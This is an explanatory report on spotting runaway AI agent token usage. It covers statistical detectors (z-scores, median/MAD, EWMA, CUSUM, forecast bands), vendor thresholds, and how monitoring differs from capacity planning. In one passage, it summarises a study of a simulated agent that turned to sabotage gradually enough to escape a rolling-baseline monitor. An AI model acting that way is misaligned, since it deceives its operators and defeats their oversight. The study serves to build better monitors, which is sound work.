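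Vantage's cloud cost tracking tool hides the latest two days of data by default because they are often incomplete. With that setting, a customer hit by the Gemini key theft of 11 and 12 February would have seen the first day's charges on the 13th, after the theft was over.

Live measurements are available much sooner than the bill. An agent's program can count tokens as each response arrives, and Anthropic's usage service is only minutes behind. The bill is still worth checking afterwards for calls that bypassed the agent.

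### How many organisations can trace costs to an agent

TechRadar reports that in Splunk's State of Observability 2026 survey, 91% of "observability leaders" and 69% of other respondents said they could accurately attribute AI costs to particular agents, models and workloads. TechRadar doesn't explain how Splunk chose the leaders or how many there were, so the overall share could be anywhere between 69% and 91%.

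Both figures probably overstate how many organisations could find a runaway agent in time. Respondents were judging their own abilities, and the question combined tasks of very different difficulty. A provider's usage report splits costs by model, but splitting them by agent requires separate keys for each agent or the operator's own records. Someone who can attribute last month's bill may still be unable to attribute spending from the last ten minutes. In the same survey, 55% said they couldn't effectively control their AI costs.

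Another reason for caution is that only 11% of respondents to Elastic's survey had OpenTelemetry in production, up from 6% in 2025. The samples differ, but if Splunk's figures are roughly right, most organisations that can attribute costs must be doing so without OpenTelemetry, perhaps with separate keys or a vendor's own tools.

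## How a spike is told from normal variation

An operator with a usage series has to decide how far above the baseline a value must be to trigger an alert. Engineers call a rule for making this decision a detector. A detector that is too sensitive produces false positives, which are alerts when nothing needs to be stopped or repaired. If it isn't sensitive enough, it misses runaway activity.

In the formulas that follow, x(t) is the value of the series at time t, such as the number of tokens an agent uses in one hour.

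### Fixed thresholds

The simplest detector sends an alert whenever the value passes a fixed limit L:

$$x(t) > L$$

A fixed threshold needs no history, so it works from an agent's first day. It's also easy to explain, and past runaway activity can't shift it.

Normal usage changes with the time of day. The limit L has to be higher than the 10 million tokens the support agent uses in a busy hour, say 12 million. At 02:00, a runaway agent could then use 40 times the normal amount without exceeding L.

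Fixed limits suit single sessions better, but some tasks need a higher limit than others. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that 13 of 24 legitimate workflows succeeded under a fixed spending cap of $0.10, while 22 succeeded under a limit that took the agent's progress into account.

### Z-scores

A z-score measures how unusual a value is, given how much the series normally varies:

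$$z = \frac{x(t) - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here μ is the mean of the past values and σ is their standard deviation. Suppose the support agent's totals for the same hour on seven past Tuesdays were 9.6, 10.1, 9.9, 10.4, 10.0, 9.7 and 10.3 million tokens. The mean is 10.0 million and the standard deviation is 0.29 million. A new total of 15 million has a z-score of 17. A rule that alerts at three standard deviations (3σ) would fire on any total above 10.9 million.

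The usual argument for 3σ comes from the normal distribution, or bell curve, in which about one value in 370 lies more than three standard deviations from the mean, according to the teaching site Statistics By Jim. Half of those values would be low, so an hourly series would produce a false alarm for high usage about once a month. An operator with hundreds of series would get false alarms far more often.

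Token totals may not follow the bell curve, though. An hourly total can't fall below zero, but one long session can add as many tokens as ten normal ones, so very high totals are probably more common than the curve predicts. To find the actual rate of false alarms, the operator has to run the rule on its own past data and count the alarms.

### How an unnoticed runaway becomes normal

Adding an eighth Tuesday, on which an unnoticed runaway session pushed the total to 31.0 million, raises the mean to 12.6 million and the standard deviation to 7.4 million. The new total of 15 million then has a z-score of about 0.3, which looks normal.

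The 3σ limit has risen from 10.9 million to 34.9 million tokens. If the operator always uses the last eight Tuesdays as its baseline, the limit will stay high for eight weeks, until the bad value drops out. Until then, a runaway could add more than 24 million tokens to the hour, nearly as much as 500 normal sessions, and stay below the limit. A second runaway of 31 million would be only 2.5σ above the mean. Once that value also entered the baseline, the limit would rise to about 44 million, making later runaways even harder to detect.

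Comparing the eight Tuesdays with each other under the same rule wouldn't help. According to Statistics By Jim, a z-score in a sample of n values can't exceed (n − 1)/√n, because an extreme value also inflates the standard deviation. For eight values the maximum is about 2.47, so a 3σ rule would not flag the eighth Tuesday even if its total had been 31 billion.

The median and the median absolute deviation (MAD) are much harder to distort. The median m is the middle value, or the average of the middle two. The MAD is the median distance of the past values from m. Together they give a robust z-score:

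$$z_{\text{robust}} = \frac{x(t) - m}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

The factor 1.4826 makes the scaled MAD match the standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve.

The median of the eight Tuesdays is 10.05 million. The distances from it, in order, are 0.05, 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.35, 0.35, 0.45 and 20.95, so the MAD is 0.30 and the scaled MAD is 0.44. The new total of 15 million gets a robust z-score of about 11, almost the same as without the runaway:

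| Millions of tokens | Seven normal Tuesdays | With the runaway Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10.0 | 12.6 |
| Standard deviation | 0.29 | 7.4 |
| Z-score of 15 | 17 | 0.3 |
| Median | 10.0 | 10.05 |
| Scaled MAD | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Robust z-score of 15 | 11 | 11 |

The median hardly moves because it counts the 31.0 only as one more value above the middle, however far above it is.

The robust score can still fail when four or more of eight past values are bad, so a job that ran away every other Tuesday would eventually count as normal. It also fails when more than half of the past values are identical. A small agent with no traffic on most nights has a MAD of zero, so a single customer at 02:00 would produce an infinite score. Operators can avoid this by requiring a minimum volume before any alert.

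### Comparing the same hour each week

The Tuesday figures work as a baseline because they all come from the same hour of the week. *Descriptive Statistics-Based Methods for Outlier Detection in Time Series*, a set of course notes, gives the example of a 75°F temperature, which is unremarkable over a whole year but a clear anomaly in January. The support agent averages about 4.2 million tokens an hour over a weekday, so the 5 million tokens at 02:00 in the earlier examples would look ordinary if the operator compared all hours with each other.

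A same-hour baseline gives each hour of the week its own centre and spread:

$$z_h = \frac{x(t) - m_h}{s_h}$$

Here h is the hour of the week, and m<sub>h</sub> and s<sub>h</sub> are the median and scaled MAD of past values for that hour. *From Benchmarks to Production* (2026), which describes monitoring at the French electricity company EDF, calls a value a contextual point anomaly if it is unusual only compared with the values around it. A same-hour baseline finds similar anomalies, with the hour of the week as the context.

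This method needs a lot of history because each of the 168 hours in a week gets only one new value a week. It also gives wrong results when usage differs from what is normal for that weekday, for example when a public holiday falls on a Tuesday.

Gradual growth in traffic makes the baseline too low. A baseline built from the past eight Tuesdays uses values that are four and a half weeks old on average, so if traffic grows by 2% a week, a normal total today would be about 9% above it.

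### Moving averages

An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) keeps up with growth by giving recent values more weight:

$$E(t) = \lambda x(t) + (1 - \lambda)E(t-1)$$

The operator chooses λ, a number between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.2, the newest value gets a weight of 20%, the one before it 16%, the next 12.8%, and so on. The detector compares each new value with the previous average, E(t − 1), which is the only number it needs to store.

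An average that follows recent values is also raised by runaways. If the average for the Tuesday hour was 10 million, the runaway total of 31.0 million would raise it to 14.2 million, and 15 million the next week would look normal. A steady runaway is worse, because if usage jumped from 10 to 15 million and stayed there, the average would reach about 14.5 million after ten readings, and the alerts would probably stop while the runaway continued. A smaller λ would delay this, but the baseline would also lag behind legitimate growth.

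*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) shows how hard it is to choose a baseline that avoids both false alarms and missed failures. It simulated five agents that learned from each other and tracked how the group's answers changed. With a baseline fixed early on, the detector raised repeated alarms as the agents learned normally. When the baseline was calculated from the latest 200 steps, most of those alarms disappeared, but the detector also largely missed an agent that switched to sabotage gradually over 800 steps.

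Helm and colleagues also prove that once every value in the baseline dates from after a lasting jump, the detector fires no more often than it would have without the jump. The proof assumes that readings are independent, which hourly token totals are not. Its reasoning still applies to usage data because it concerns how the operator calculates the baseline, not what the series measures.

AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* warns that a baseline frozen at launch will eventually flag every day as anomalous. It recommends updating the baseline on a rolling basis, weekly for agents that developers are still changing and monthly or less often for stable agents. Operators could also keep a second baseline from a period they have checked for runaways, and investigate any lasting gap between the two.

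### Adding up small excesses

The detectors so far judge each new value separately, so a small excess may never trigger them, however long it lasts. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds the excesses together:

$$S(t) = \max(0,\; S(t-1) + x(t) - \mu - k)$$

The detector keeps a running sum of how far each reading exceeds the expected value μ, after subtracting an allowance k for normal variation. Readings below μ + k reduce the sum, but never below zero. The detector alerts when the sum passes a threshold h.

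Suppose the support agent's total for one busy hour starts creeping up from its usual 10 million and levels off at 10.6 million. The extra 0.6 million is equivalent to 12 normal sessions. With a standard deviation of about 0.3 million, the 3σ limit is 10.9 million, so no single value ever reaches it. The operator sets k at 0.3 million and h at 1.5 million:

| Weekday | Total, in millions | Total minus 10.3 | CUSUM |
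|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 10.2 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 10.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 10.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 10.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 10.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 10.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 10.6 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 10.6 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 10.6 | 0.3 | 1.8 |

The CUSUM passes its threshold on the tenth weekday. *From Benchmarks to Production* calls this kind of pattern a collective anomaly, a run of values that would each look normal alone.

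*Sequential Change Point Detection for PSK Modulation Switching* (2026), a paper about radio signals, explains why the sum resets to zero. Without the reset, a long normal period would build up a large negative total, which a real rise would have to cancel before the sum could become positive. Without an allowance to pull the sum down during normal periods, chance variation can eventually carry it past the threshold.

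A higher threshold h makes false alarms rarer but delays the alert, a trade-off that *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) traces back to 1954 work by the statistician E. S. Page. In the example, doubling h to 3 million would postpone the alert from the tenth weekday to the fifteenth.

Operators can set the threshold h without examples of runaways, which many won't have. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) does this when testing CUSUM, EWMA and three other detectors on conversations with language models. It uses only stable conversations to pick the most sensitive threshold that keeps false alarms at or below a chosen rate.

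CUSUM responds the same way to legitimate growth and to a slow runaway, because both produce a steady excess over μ. It also takes a long time to recover from a large spike. After a single total of 31 million, the sum would be 20.7 million and fall by 0.3 million with each normal reading, so the alert would last more than 60 readings unless someone reset it.

### Forecast bands

A forecast band combines several of these ideas. A statistical model predicts the next value f(t) from the trend, the time of day and perhaps known events such as holidays, and also estimates its typical error s(t). The detector alerts when the value rises above the band:

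$$x(t) > f(t) + c \cdot s(t)$$

The operator chooses c, often 2 or 3. Operators also use such forecasts to plan capacity. For anomaly detection, a forecast band can account for both weekly patterns and growth, which a same-hour median alone can't.

However, past incidents in the training data can distort the forecast. A straight line fitted to the eight Tuesdays slopes upward because of the final 31.0 million and predicts more than 20 million for the ninth, so the new total of 15 million would look unusually low. Monitoring products use better models than a straight line, but an operator should still remove known incidents from the data before training one. Working out why a forecast band triggered an alert is also harder than working out why a fixed threshold did.

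### Thresholds that vendors and engineers recommend

AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* recommends collecting two to four weeks of data before setting thresholds, because detectors with too little history produce false positives that make people stop trusting them. It then suggests Amazon's own forecast-band tool, with a warning at 2σ and a critical alert at 3σ. For particular problems it offers these starting thresholds:

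| Problem | Alert level |
|---|---|
| Token spike from a reasoning loop | 5 times the session average |
| Surge in tool calls | 3 times the baseline rate |
| Growth in stored memory | 2 times per hour |
| Rising cost of a workflow with several agents | 2 times the historical average |

The token threshold would suit the support agent well. Five times the average is 250,000 tokens, which a session stuck in a growing loop would pass on its 26th call, after about 13 minutes. The threshold might not suit a coding agent, given the spread between runs that Bai and colleagues measured.

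The tool-call threshold would catch a single looping session only at night if it were applied to hourly totals. A session that makes a call every 30 seconds adds 120 calls to the hour, and the baseline is about 1,800 calls in a busy hour and about 45 at 02:00.

Two to four weeks is also short for a same-hour baseline. Four weeks contain only four Tuesdays, and two abnormal ones would distort even the median. If weekdays are similar enough, the operator can pool Monday to Friday to get 20 values for each hour. The 2σ warning needs caution because, if usage is normally distributed, it would fire on an hourly series about every other day by chance.

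Security engineers use similar rules. KQL Search's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reproduces a query for finding cost spikes in Copilot, Microsoft's office assistant. The listed author is David Alonso, not Microsoft, and the release date is 20 May 2026. Copilot's activity log doesn't expose token totals, so the query counts messages instead, for each combination of agent and user. It fires if the latest hour has more than 100 messages and also meets either of two conditions:

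- The count is at least 3 times the median hour of the past seven days.
- The count is more than 2 times the 95th percentile, the level that only 5% of hours exceed.

Alonso, in *Foundry*, applies the same multipliers to token counts for agents on another Microsoft platform, with a minimum of 50,000 tokens an hour.

The minimum volume prevents alerts about agents with very little usage, but the token version would work badly for the support agent because it compares busy hours with nights and weekends. The agent averages 3.2 million tokens an hour over a whole week, and the median is probably lower. Three times the median would then be less than 10 million, so every normal busy hour would trigger an alert. The query also treats missing history as zero, so a new agent will trigger an alert in the first hour that it passes the minimum.

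These multipliers are rules of thumb. AWS calls its figures reasonable initial thresholds but cites no test of them, and Alonso reports no test results for the queries. There seems to be no published test of any of the multipliers on usage data from real agents.

Not all monitoring projects use a limit of three standard deviations (3σ). *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 model services every hour for more than four months, looking for unannounced changes to the models. It reported a change only when its measure was at least 12 standard deviations above the running mean and above a fixed minimum. The measure was not token use, so this isn't a recommendation to use 12σ for usage data.

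Microsoft advises customers to write their own rules, because each organisation's agents behave differently, and to tune the thresholds on real data. An operator can test a rule by replaying several weeks of its own records and counting the alerts, then adding an artificial loop to the records to see how soon the rule fires.

### A test on agent sessions

The most relevant published test examines individual sessions. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, August 2026), a single-author preprint, used 2,823 sessions run by three small open models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In most of the failed sessions, Dubey had deliberately introduced the fault, such as a loop, a series of tool errors or a corrupted document.

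The detector learns only from healthy sessions. At each step it predicts the next step, including the text the agent writes, the action it takes and how certain the model is of its words. A CUSUM then adds up the prediction errors over the session. Dubey set the alarm threshold so that only a chosen share of healthy sessions, the false-alarm budget, would exceed it.

At the same false-alarm budget, the detector caught 57% of failures on a long research task with Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, and 38% with Gemini. Dubey attributes the gap to the Gemini sessions ending sooner. They ran for a median of four steps after the fault began, compared with eight for Qwen, so the CUSUM had less time to build up. Among failures that ran equally long after the fault began, the rates were 56% for Qwen and 53% for Gemini. Runaway sessions should be easier to catch because they keep going, and the detector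 caught between 48% and 100% of loops, depending on the set of sessions. But even a 5% budget, which Dubey uses in some tests, would mean about 100 false alarms every weekday for the support agent.

Dubey also reports the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. The AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen failed session a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every failed session scores higher than every healthy one.

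When Dubey calibrated the detector on Qwen and used it on Meta's Llama, with matching tasks, tools and faults, the AUROC fell to 0.527 and the detector raised false alarms on 75% of healthy sessions. Recalibrating on Llama's own sessions raised the AUROC to 0.885. An operator who switches models will therefore probably need a new baseline. Toruk's token counts suggest the same for simpler measures.

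A good AUROC doesn't guarantee useful alarms. On 1,882 sessions from an outside dataset, the detector had an AUROC of 0.745 but caught only 4.8% of failures at a 5% alarm budget, about as many as flagging 5% of sessions at random would catch. The detector still ranked failed sessions fairly well, but its threshold didn't suit the new data.

Dubey's study is good evidence for recalibrating after a change of model, and some evidence for using CUSUM inside sessions. It doesn't test hourly totals or AWS's multipliers. In one comparison, the simpler method of recalculating the agent's stated total from its tool results did better than the statistical detector. It caught 60% of failures with no false positives among 63 healthy sessions, while the detector caught 54% and wrongly flagged 11 of the 63.

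### Benchmarks and their critics

Most of the evidence for hourly series comes from benchmarks, which are datasets with labelled anomalies. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) uses three that include operational data. AIOPS comes from large internet services, Yahoo from real and simulated servers, and NAB from IT systems, social media and transport. They contain traffic spikes much like those an agent might cause, but none includes data on AI agents' token use.

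According to *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025), Wu and Keogh argued that most of the time series commonly used to benchmark anomaly detection have anomalies so obvious that a single line of code can find them. The labels can also be wrong. *PaAno* (2026) notes that some values labelled as anomalies look exactly like normal ones.

*PaAno* also criticises a scoring practice called point adjustment, which credits a detector with finding a whole anomalous stretch if it flags any one moment in it. A detector that flags 5% of minutes at random has about a 95% chance of flagging at least one minute of an hour-long anomaly, and would then get credit for all 60.

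TSB-AD, a newer benchmark with more than 1,000 series, was designed to correct these problems. According to the summary of its results in *EngineAD* (2026), simpler statistical methods often outperform advanced neural networks, while large pretrained models do well mainly on isolated spikes. *Fault Detection in Solar Thermal Systems using Probabilistic Reconstructions* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the least flawed benchmarks.

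Simple methods can also do well because the tests are easy. *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (Röchner, Klüttermann and colleagues, 2025) reports that checking for extreme values is competitive with the best deep learning methods on current benchmarks, even though it fails on some simple artificial cases. The paper covers anomaly detection in general, not only time series. Still, an operator has little reason to start with a neural network when a same-hour median and a CUSUM are easier to check and may work just as well.

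A detector that does well on benchmarks may not do well on an operator's own systems. *Open Challenges in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Müller, 2025) draws on cloud systems in use to argue that research neglects data that arrive continuously and the people who work alongside the detector. *Detect, Explain, Interpret* (2026) adds that existing benchmarks label only whether a moment is anomalous, not what kind of anomaly it is. A detector could therefore get a perfect score even if it raised the same alert for a runaway agent as for a successful sale.

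## Capacity planning and anomaly detection compared

Operators planning capacity forecast how much load they will have to serve in the coming weeks or months, so that they can arrange enough capacity and money in time. They also use forecasts to detect anomalies, by judging whether the current load should exist. Capacity planners usually assume that past usage was real demand, but that assumption is false if a runaway agent generated some of it.

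*Capacity Planning*, a chapter in the textbook *The Practice of Cloud System Administration*, describes the aims of planning as preventing interruptions from a lack of capacity and avoiding spending on capacity before it is needed. For a company that runs its own servers, capacity means machines. The shop with the support agent rents its model, so its capacity is mostly the quota, or rate limit, that the provider sets, plus the money to pay for usage.

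### Organic and inorganic growth

Google's *Introduction*, the first chapter of a book on how Google keeps its services running, distinguishes organic growth, which comes from customers adopting and using a product, from inorganic growth. Inorganic growth comes from events such as launches and marketing campaigns. Planners can estimate organic growth by extending past demand, but someone has to tell them about upcoming launches. In *SRE Best Practices for Capacity Management*, Quesada Torres and Colish (2020) therefore start with a forecast from past demand and add any planned services, features and campaigns. They do this for several future dates, such as three months, six months and a year ahead.

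Organic growth can be fast. Between December 2025 and March 2026, the share of Uber's 5,000 engineers who used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, rose from 32% to 84%, according to the database company Cockroach Labs (2026). Uber reportedly used up its 2026 AI coding budget within four months (Fortune, 2026). Adoption alone may not explain that. If adoption rose steadily and each user cost the same every month, January to April would have cost about nine times as much as December. Uber must have budgeted less than 12 times December's spending, or each engineer was also using more.

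Inorganic growth can be even more abrupt. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* describes how a website for following Santa's journey brought Google's satellite image service 25 times its normal peak traffic on Christmas Eve 2011. Nobody could have predicted this spike from earlier weeks' traffic, but the people who built the website knew in advance what day it would come.

### Two uses of one forecast

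Both jobs can start from the same forecast, but an error in it has different consequences for each:

| | Capacity planning | Anomaly detection |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How much load will we have to serve? | Should the present load exist? |
| Horizon | Weeks to years | Minutes to days |
| Level of detail | Totals for an agent or the whole company, especially at peak times | Sessions, customers, keys and hourly totals |
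| What counts as an error | Too much or too little capacity | A missed runaway or a false positive |
| If the forecast is too high | The company may pay for unused capacity | A runaway can go unnoticed |
| If the forecast is too low | Customers get slow answers or none | False positives waste time and may lead staff to block customers |
| Action | Add or reduce capacity | Investigate, and stop the agent if necessary |

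Suppose the support agent's traffic grows by 10% a month, and the planner thinks the true rate could be between 8% and 12%. In six months, 100 million tokens a weekday would become 177 million at the expected rate, with a range of 159 to 197 million. The planner would arrange capacity for at least 197 million, because running short means turning customers away.

Anomaly detection compares today's usage with today's forecast. If the forecast is 100 million and the agent uses 140 million, the difference of 40 million is five standard deviations, using the 8% standard deviation assumed earlier for weekday totals. That is more than enough to trigger an alert. The total is abnormal today even though it would be well within the capacity arranged for six months' time.

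### A runaway that looks like growth

The exchange between the support agent and an out-of-office reply added 30 sessions an hour. If it ran day and night at a slightly higher rate of 33 an hour, it would add about 800 sessions and 40 million tokens a day. Usage growing 10% a month would take about three and a half months to increase by the same amount.

A detector on the daily total should catch this on the first full day. If nobody has set one up, the first person to notice may be a planner looking at monthly averages, which make the jump look gradual. If the exchange starts in the middle of a month, the weekday average rises from 100 million to 120 million and then to 140 million, even without any real growth.

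A planner who takes the 140 million as real demand and expects 10% monthly growth would forecast 248 million in six months, when customers would need 177 million. Recalculating the growth rate makes the error much worse. The total would have been about 75 million three months earlier, so growth would appear to be 23% a month, and the six-month forecast would be 486 million.

The cost depends on how the shop buys capacity. If it reserves capacity, it could pay for nearly three times what its customers need. If it pays by the token, the higher quota itself may cost nothing, but the exchange would keep running up charges. Over six months, the exchange would use about 7.2 billion tokens, as much as 72 normal weekdays. The error may also outlast the exchange, because each quarter's capacity plan builds on the expected results of earlier plans, as Google's *Software Engineering in SRE* explains.

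Breaking down the total can reveal the mistake. Growth in customers would probably raise usage by a similar percentage at all times, while this exchange adds the same amount every hour:

| Millions of tokens | Normal | After 40% growth | With the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday total | 100 | 140 | 140 |
| Busy hour | 10 | 14 | 11.7 |
| Hour from 02:00 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 1.9 |
| Weekend day | 20 | 28 | 60 |

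This comparison misses some runaways. If a fault made the agent repeat every lookup several times, the wasted usage would rise and fall with customer traffic and could raise all four figures by the same percentage. Google lists a loss of efficiency, where a service needs more resources for the same demand, among the changes that can disrupt a capacity plan. To separate efficiency from demand, the planner can forecast the number of customers and multiply it by the tokens used per customer. Either fault would then appear as a rise in tokens per customer.

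RapidFlow Automation's *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming* tells a widely repeated story about this mistake. A team assumed that rising costs came from user growth, but two agents were endlessly asking each other for clarification. The details are unreliable. The agents supposedly ran for 11 days, but the newsletter lists costs for four weeks, and these add up to $25,658, not $47,000. Anhaia's *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself* traces the story to a Medium post, which the website Tech Startups picked up in November 2025. Even if the story is accurate, user growth was a poor explanation because costs rose sevenfold in each of two successive weeks.

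### How automatic scaling hides a runaway

When the number of machines is fixed, a runaway agent competes with customers for capacity. Responses slow down or fail, and someone investigates. Many companies avoid such slowdowns with automatic scaling, which adds machines or copies of a program as load rises, but this also removes the symptom that would have exposed the runaway agent.

The software engineer Jones (2019) describes this from experience in *Auto scaling changes performance bugs from an outage into a cost problem*. If a new version of a program does ten times as much work as it should, good automatic scaling keeps it running at the same speed and only the bill changes. Because billing data is usually delayed, it can take several days for anyone to notice. Jones says he has introduced such bugs more than once, at a cost of at least tens of thousands of dollars.

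A rented language model can behave in the same way even if the operator has no scaling software, because the provider runs the machines. As long as the support agent stays within its quota, a loop may not affect other customers' waiting times. Monitoring for speed and errors, which most companies already have, would then show nothing wrong.

Scaling software can also use up the whole quota by itself. Google's *Managing Load* gives the example of a bug that makes servers use processing power without doing useful work. The scaling software responds to the high usage by adding servers, which have the same bug, until it has used up the quota. Google recommends setting a maximum number of servers and having a simple way to switch the scaling off.

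A maximum helps only if it is low enough. Buildkite, which runs automated builds and tests for software developers, had an outage on 25 August 2026 that began when a new release used up the spare capacity on its machines. *Thoughts on the Buildkite Aug 25 incident* (Surfing Complexity, 2026) reports that scaling software was also trying to add copies of some background programs at the time. The copies couldn't start until new machines were ready, so the load figures didn't improve and the software requested more copies. When the machines became available, the rush of changes overwhelmed the internal directory that programs use to find each other, and services failed for all customers.

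Buildkite had set the maximum high to make sure it had enough capacity, and meant to lower it later. The fault had nothing to do with AI agents, but an operator choosing an agent's quota faces the same conflict, because a higher limit reduces the risk of turning customers away but lets a runaway agent use more resources.

### The quota as an accidental circuit breaker

A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically stops or pauses an agent that reaches a limit. A tight quota can unintentionally act as one, but it applies to runaway sessions and customers alike.

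Suppose the support agent has a quota of 12 million tokens an hour. In a busy hour, customers need 10 million and a loop requests another 5 million. The provider has to refuse 3 million of the 15 million, or 20%. If it refuses the same share of customer and loop traffic, customers lose 2 million tokens, equivalent to 40 of the hour's 200 sessions. At 02:00, the quota wouldn't stop the same loop, for the same reason that a fixed threshold misses it. The quota therefore limits the loop only in busy hours, when refusals affect the most customers.

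With the out-of-office exchange, the busy hour would reach 11.7 million tokens, just below the quota. A month of 10% growth would then push it over, and some customers would get no answer, which would at least make the problem visible. The operator could find the exchange by investigating, or could just raise the quota, which would satisfy the customers but let the exchange continue.

Some providers can raise quotas automatically. Google Cloud offers a quota adjuster that checks whether peak usage is approaching a limit and, if so, tries to raise the limit, typically by 10–20%. The limits it covers include requests per minute to models that generate content on Vertex AI, Google's AI platform. Five increases of 15% would double a limit. The adjuster never tries to lower a limit, so the increase would remain after a runaway had ended. Google Cloud's *Implement common use cases* also shows developers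 how to request more quota whenever usage passes 80%.

These tools prevent outages, but they can't determine whether the extra usage is legitimate. Google Cloud's *Enable the quota adjuster* says the adjuster can respond to "planned or unplanned increases in usage", and a runaway agent causes an unplanned increase. Operators can reduce the risk by setting a manual cap, which exempts a quota from automatic increases. They can also set an alert for each increase the adjuster requests and check the cause.

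Separate quotas limit the damage without requiring a low overall limit. Google suggests giving each service its own quota so that a surge in one doesn't leave the rest without capacity. If each of the shop's agents had its own quota, a looping support agent could still use up its quota and leave its own customers without help, but it couldn't stop the delivery or returns agents.

### Mistaking customers for a fault

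The opposite error is to treat real growth as an anomaly and slow it down or block it. If a successful sale brought 280 customers to the support agent in a busy hour, the agent would need 14 million tokens to answer them all. Holding it to its usual 10 million would leave 80 of them without an answer. If the payment system failed at 02:00 and 95 extra customers wrote in, pausing the agent because of the spike would leave them without help.

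Real demand can grow far beyond what a capacity plan allows for. GitHub, which hosts code for software developers, started a plan in October 2025 to increase its capacity tenfold. By February 2026 it had concluded that it needed to design for 30 times its scale at the time, mainly because developers were using coding agents much more (GitHub, 2026). Blocking that traffic as abnormal would have blocked paying customers. Some of it may still have been waste, since a customer's runaway agent can look like ordinary demand to the supplier. GitHub's counts of code changes and requests don't show which ones came from agents stuck in loops.

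The 2016 launch of the mobile game Pokémon GO brought both real growth and wasted traffic. Google reports that Niantic, the game's developer, had tested its systems at five times its most optimistic traffic estimate, but the launch brought nearly 50 times that estimate. When the systems later became overloaded, players' phones automatically retried failed requests, often at the same moment, which produced spikes of 20 times the previous worldwide peak.

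Google's engineers limited the game's traffic, with Niantic's agreement, until its systems recovered. Limiting real customers was reasonable because the overloaded systems couldn't serve them all anyway. But planning permanent capacity for the 20-fold spikes would have been a mistake, because they came largely from the app's retries. Niantic curbed the spikes by changing the app to spread its retries out.

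If serving demand costs too much, an operator may also limit it even when it knows the demand is real. TechRadar's *Elon Musk says Grok Bot was throttled because costs were ‘unsustainably high’* reports that Musk deliberately lowered usage limits for the Grok Bot agent, and that users complained about reaching them unusually fast. Companies also have an incentive to limit their own agents. In the Splunk survey covered by TechRadar, 60% of respondents said that spikes in AI bills strained their finances more than a higher but steady cost would.

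The harm from a false alarm depends on how much the operator stops. Pausing one session that has used 100 times the normal number of tokens affects one customer at most, so the operator can do it on fairly weak evidence. Throttling the whole agent can affect hundreds of customers, so it makes sense to check first whether the extra sessions come from real customers, unless spending is rising too fast to wait.

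### What planners and detectors need from each other

Whoever runs the detectors needs to know about planned launches. A useful notice gives the start and end dates, the size of the expected increase, and whether the increase will be in sessions, calls per session or tokens per call. In a small company, a shared calendar may be enough. Google has a team of engineers dedicated to the technical side of launches, who would be well placed to send these notices.

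The notice should change the forecast, but the alerts should stay on. Suppose the shop expects a sale to bring 50% more customers, so the forecast for a busy hour rises from 10 to 15 million tokens. If the sale goes as planned and a loop adds 5 million, the total of 20 million would still exceed the forecast. But if the sale brings no extra customers, the loop would bring the total to 15 million, as if the sale had succeeded. The operator would have to check the number of sessions, which would be about 200 instead of the expected 300.

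In return, the planner needs a record of confirmed runaways. AWS recommends sending anomalies caused by an agent to its developers and those caused by infrastructure to the operations team. The planner should also receive the start and end times of each confirmed runaway and an estimate of the excess tokens. Quesada Torres and Colish similarly suggest recording outages and maintenance to help filter out distorted data.

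The planner should subtract only the excess usage, because deleting the whole day would also remove real demand. If the agent used 140 million tokens in a day and customer requests accounted for 100 million of them, the corrected figure is 100 million. If loops occur regularly, the planner should still budget for them but can keep that allowance separate from the growth forecast.

Refused requests need the opposite correction. If a quota blocked 40 customers in an hour, the token records would show less demand than there was, and a planner using them would ask for too little capacity. Pokémon GO had this problem because the monitoring of incoming requests didn't include connections the overloaded servers had refused. Quesada Torres and Colish recommend tracking how many requests the system throttles. The operator should still check what those requests were, because an agent that retries each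 refused call will inflate the count.

Sometimes the planner has to decide before anyone has explained an increase. If 40 million tokens a day are unexplained, the six-month forecast would be 177 million a day if they come from a runaway agent that the operator stops, or 248 million if they come from customers. The shop could raise its quota for a month while it investigates, and put off any long-term purchase until it knows which forecast to use.

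## Test traffic in production

An unexplained rise in usage may come from the operator's own developers testing the system. Test traffic is activity meant to check a system rather than to serve a real user or business task. A test session with the support agent makes the same kinds of model calls as a customer's session and costs about the same, so it adds to the usage series in the same way.

### How tests reach production

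Some tests have to run on the live system, while others end up there by mistake:

- Developers hold trial sessions with the live agent to see how it answers. A quick check after a release is deliberate, but developers who do their everyday work this way have often just never set up a separate copy.
- Automated regression suites rerun a fixed set of cases to make sure that a change hasn't broken anything. They rarely need the production key. Someone may have copied it into the suite's settings, and because the tests run fine, nobody notices.
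- Synthetic probes send the agent a simple question every few minutes to check that it still answers. They are deliberate, and they would be useless anywhere else.
- Load tests send a large number of requests to find out how much the system can handle. They are deliberate if the team has scheduled them, and a mistake if the script has the wrong address.
- Replayed requests are recordings of real traffic that developers send to a new version of the agent, and shadowed requests are live copies. The copying is deliberate, but letting the copies reach real tools is a mistake, because a customer could then get the same refund twice.

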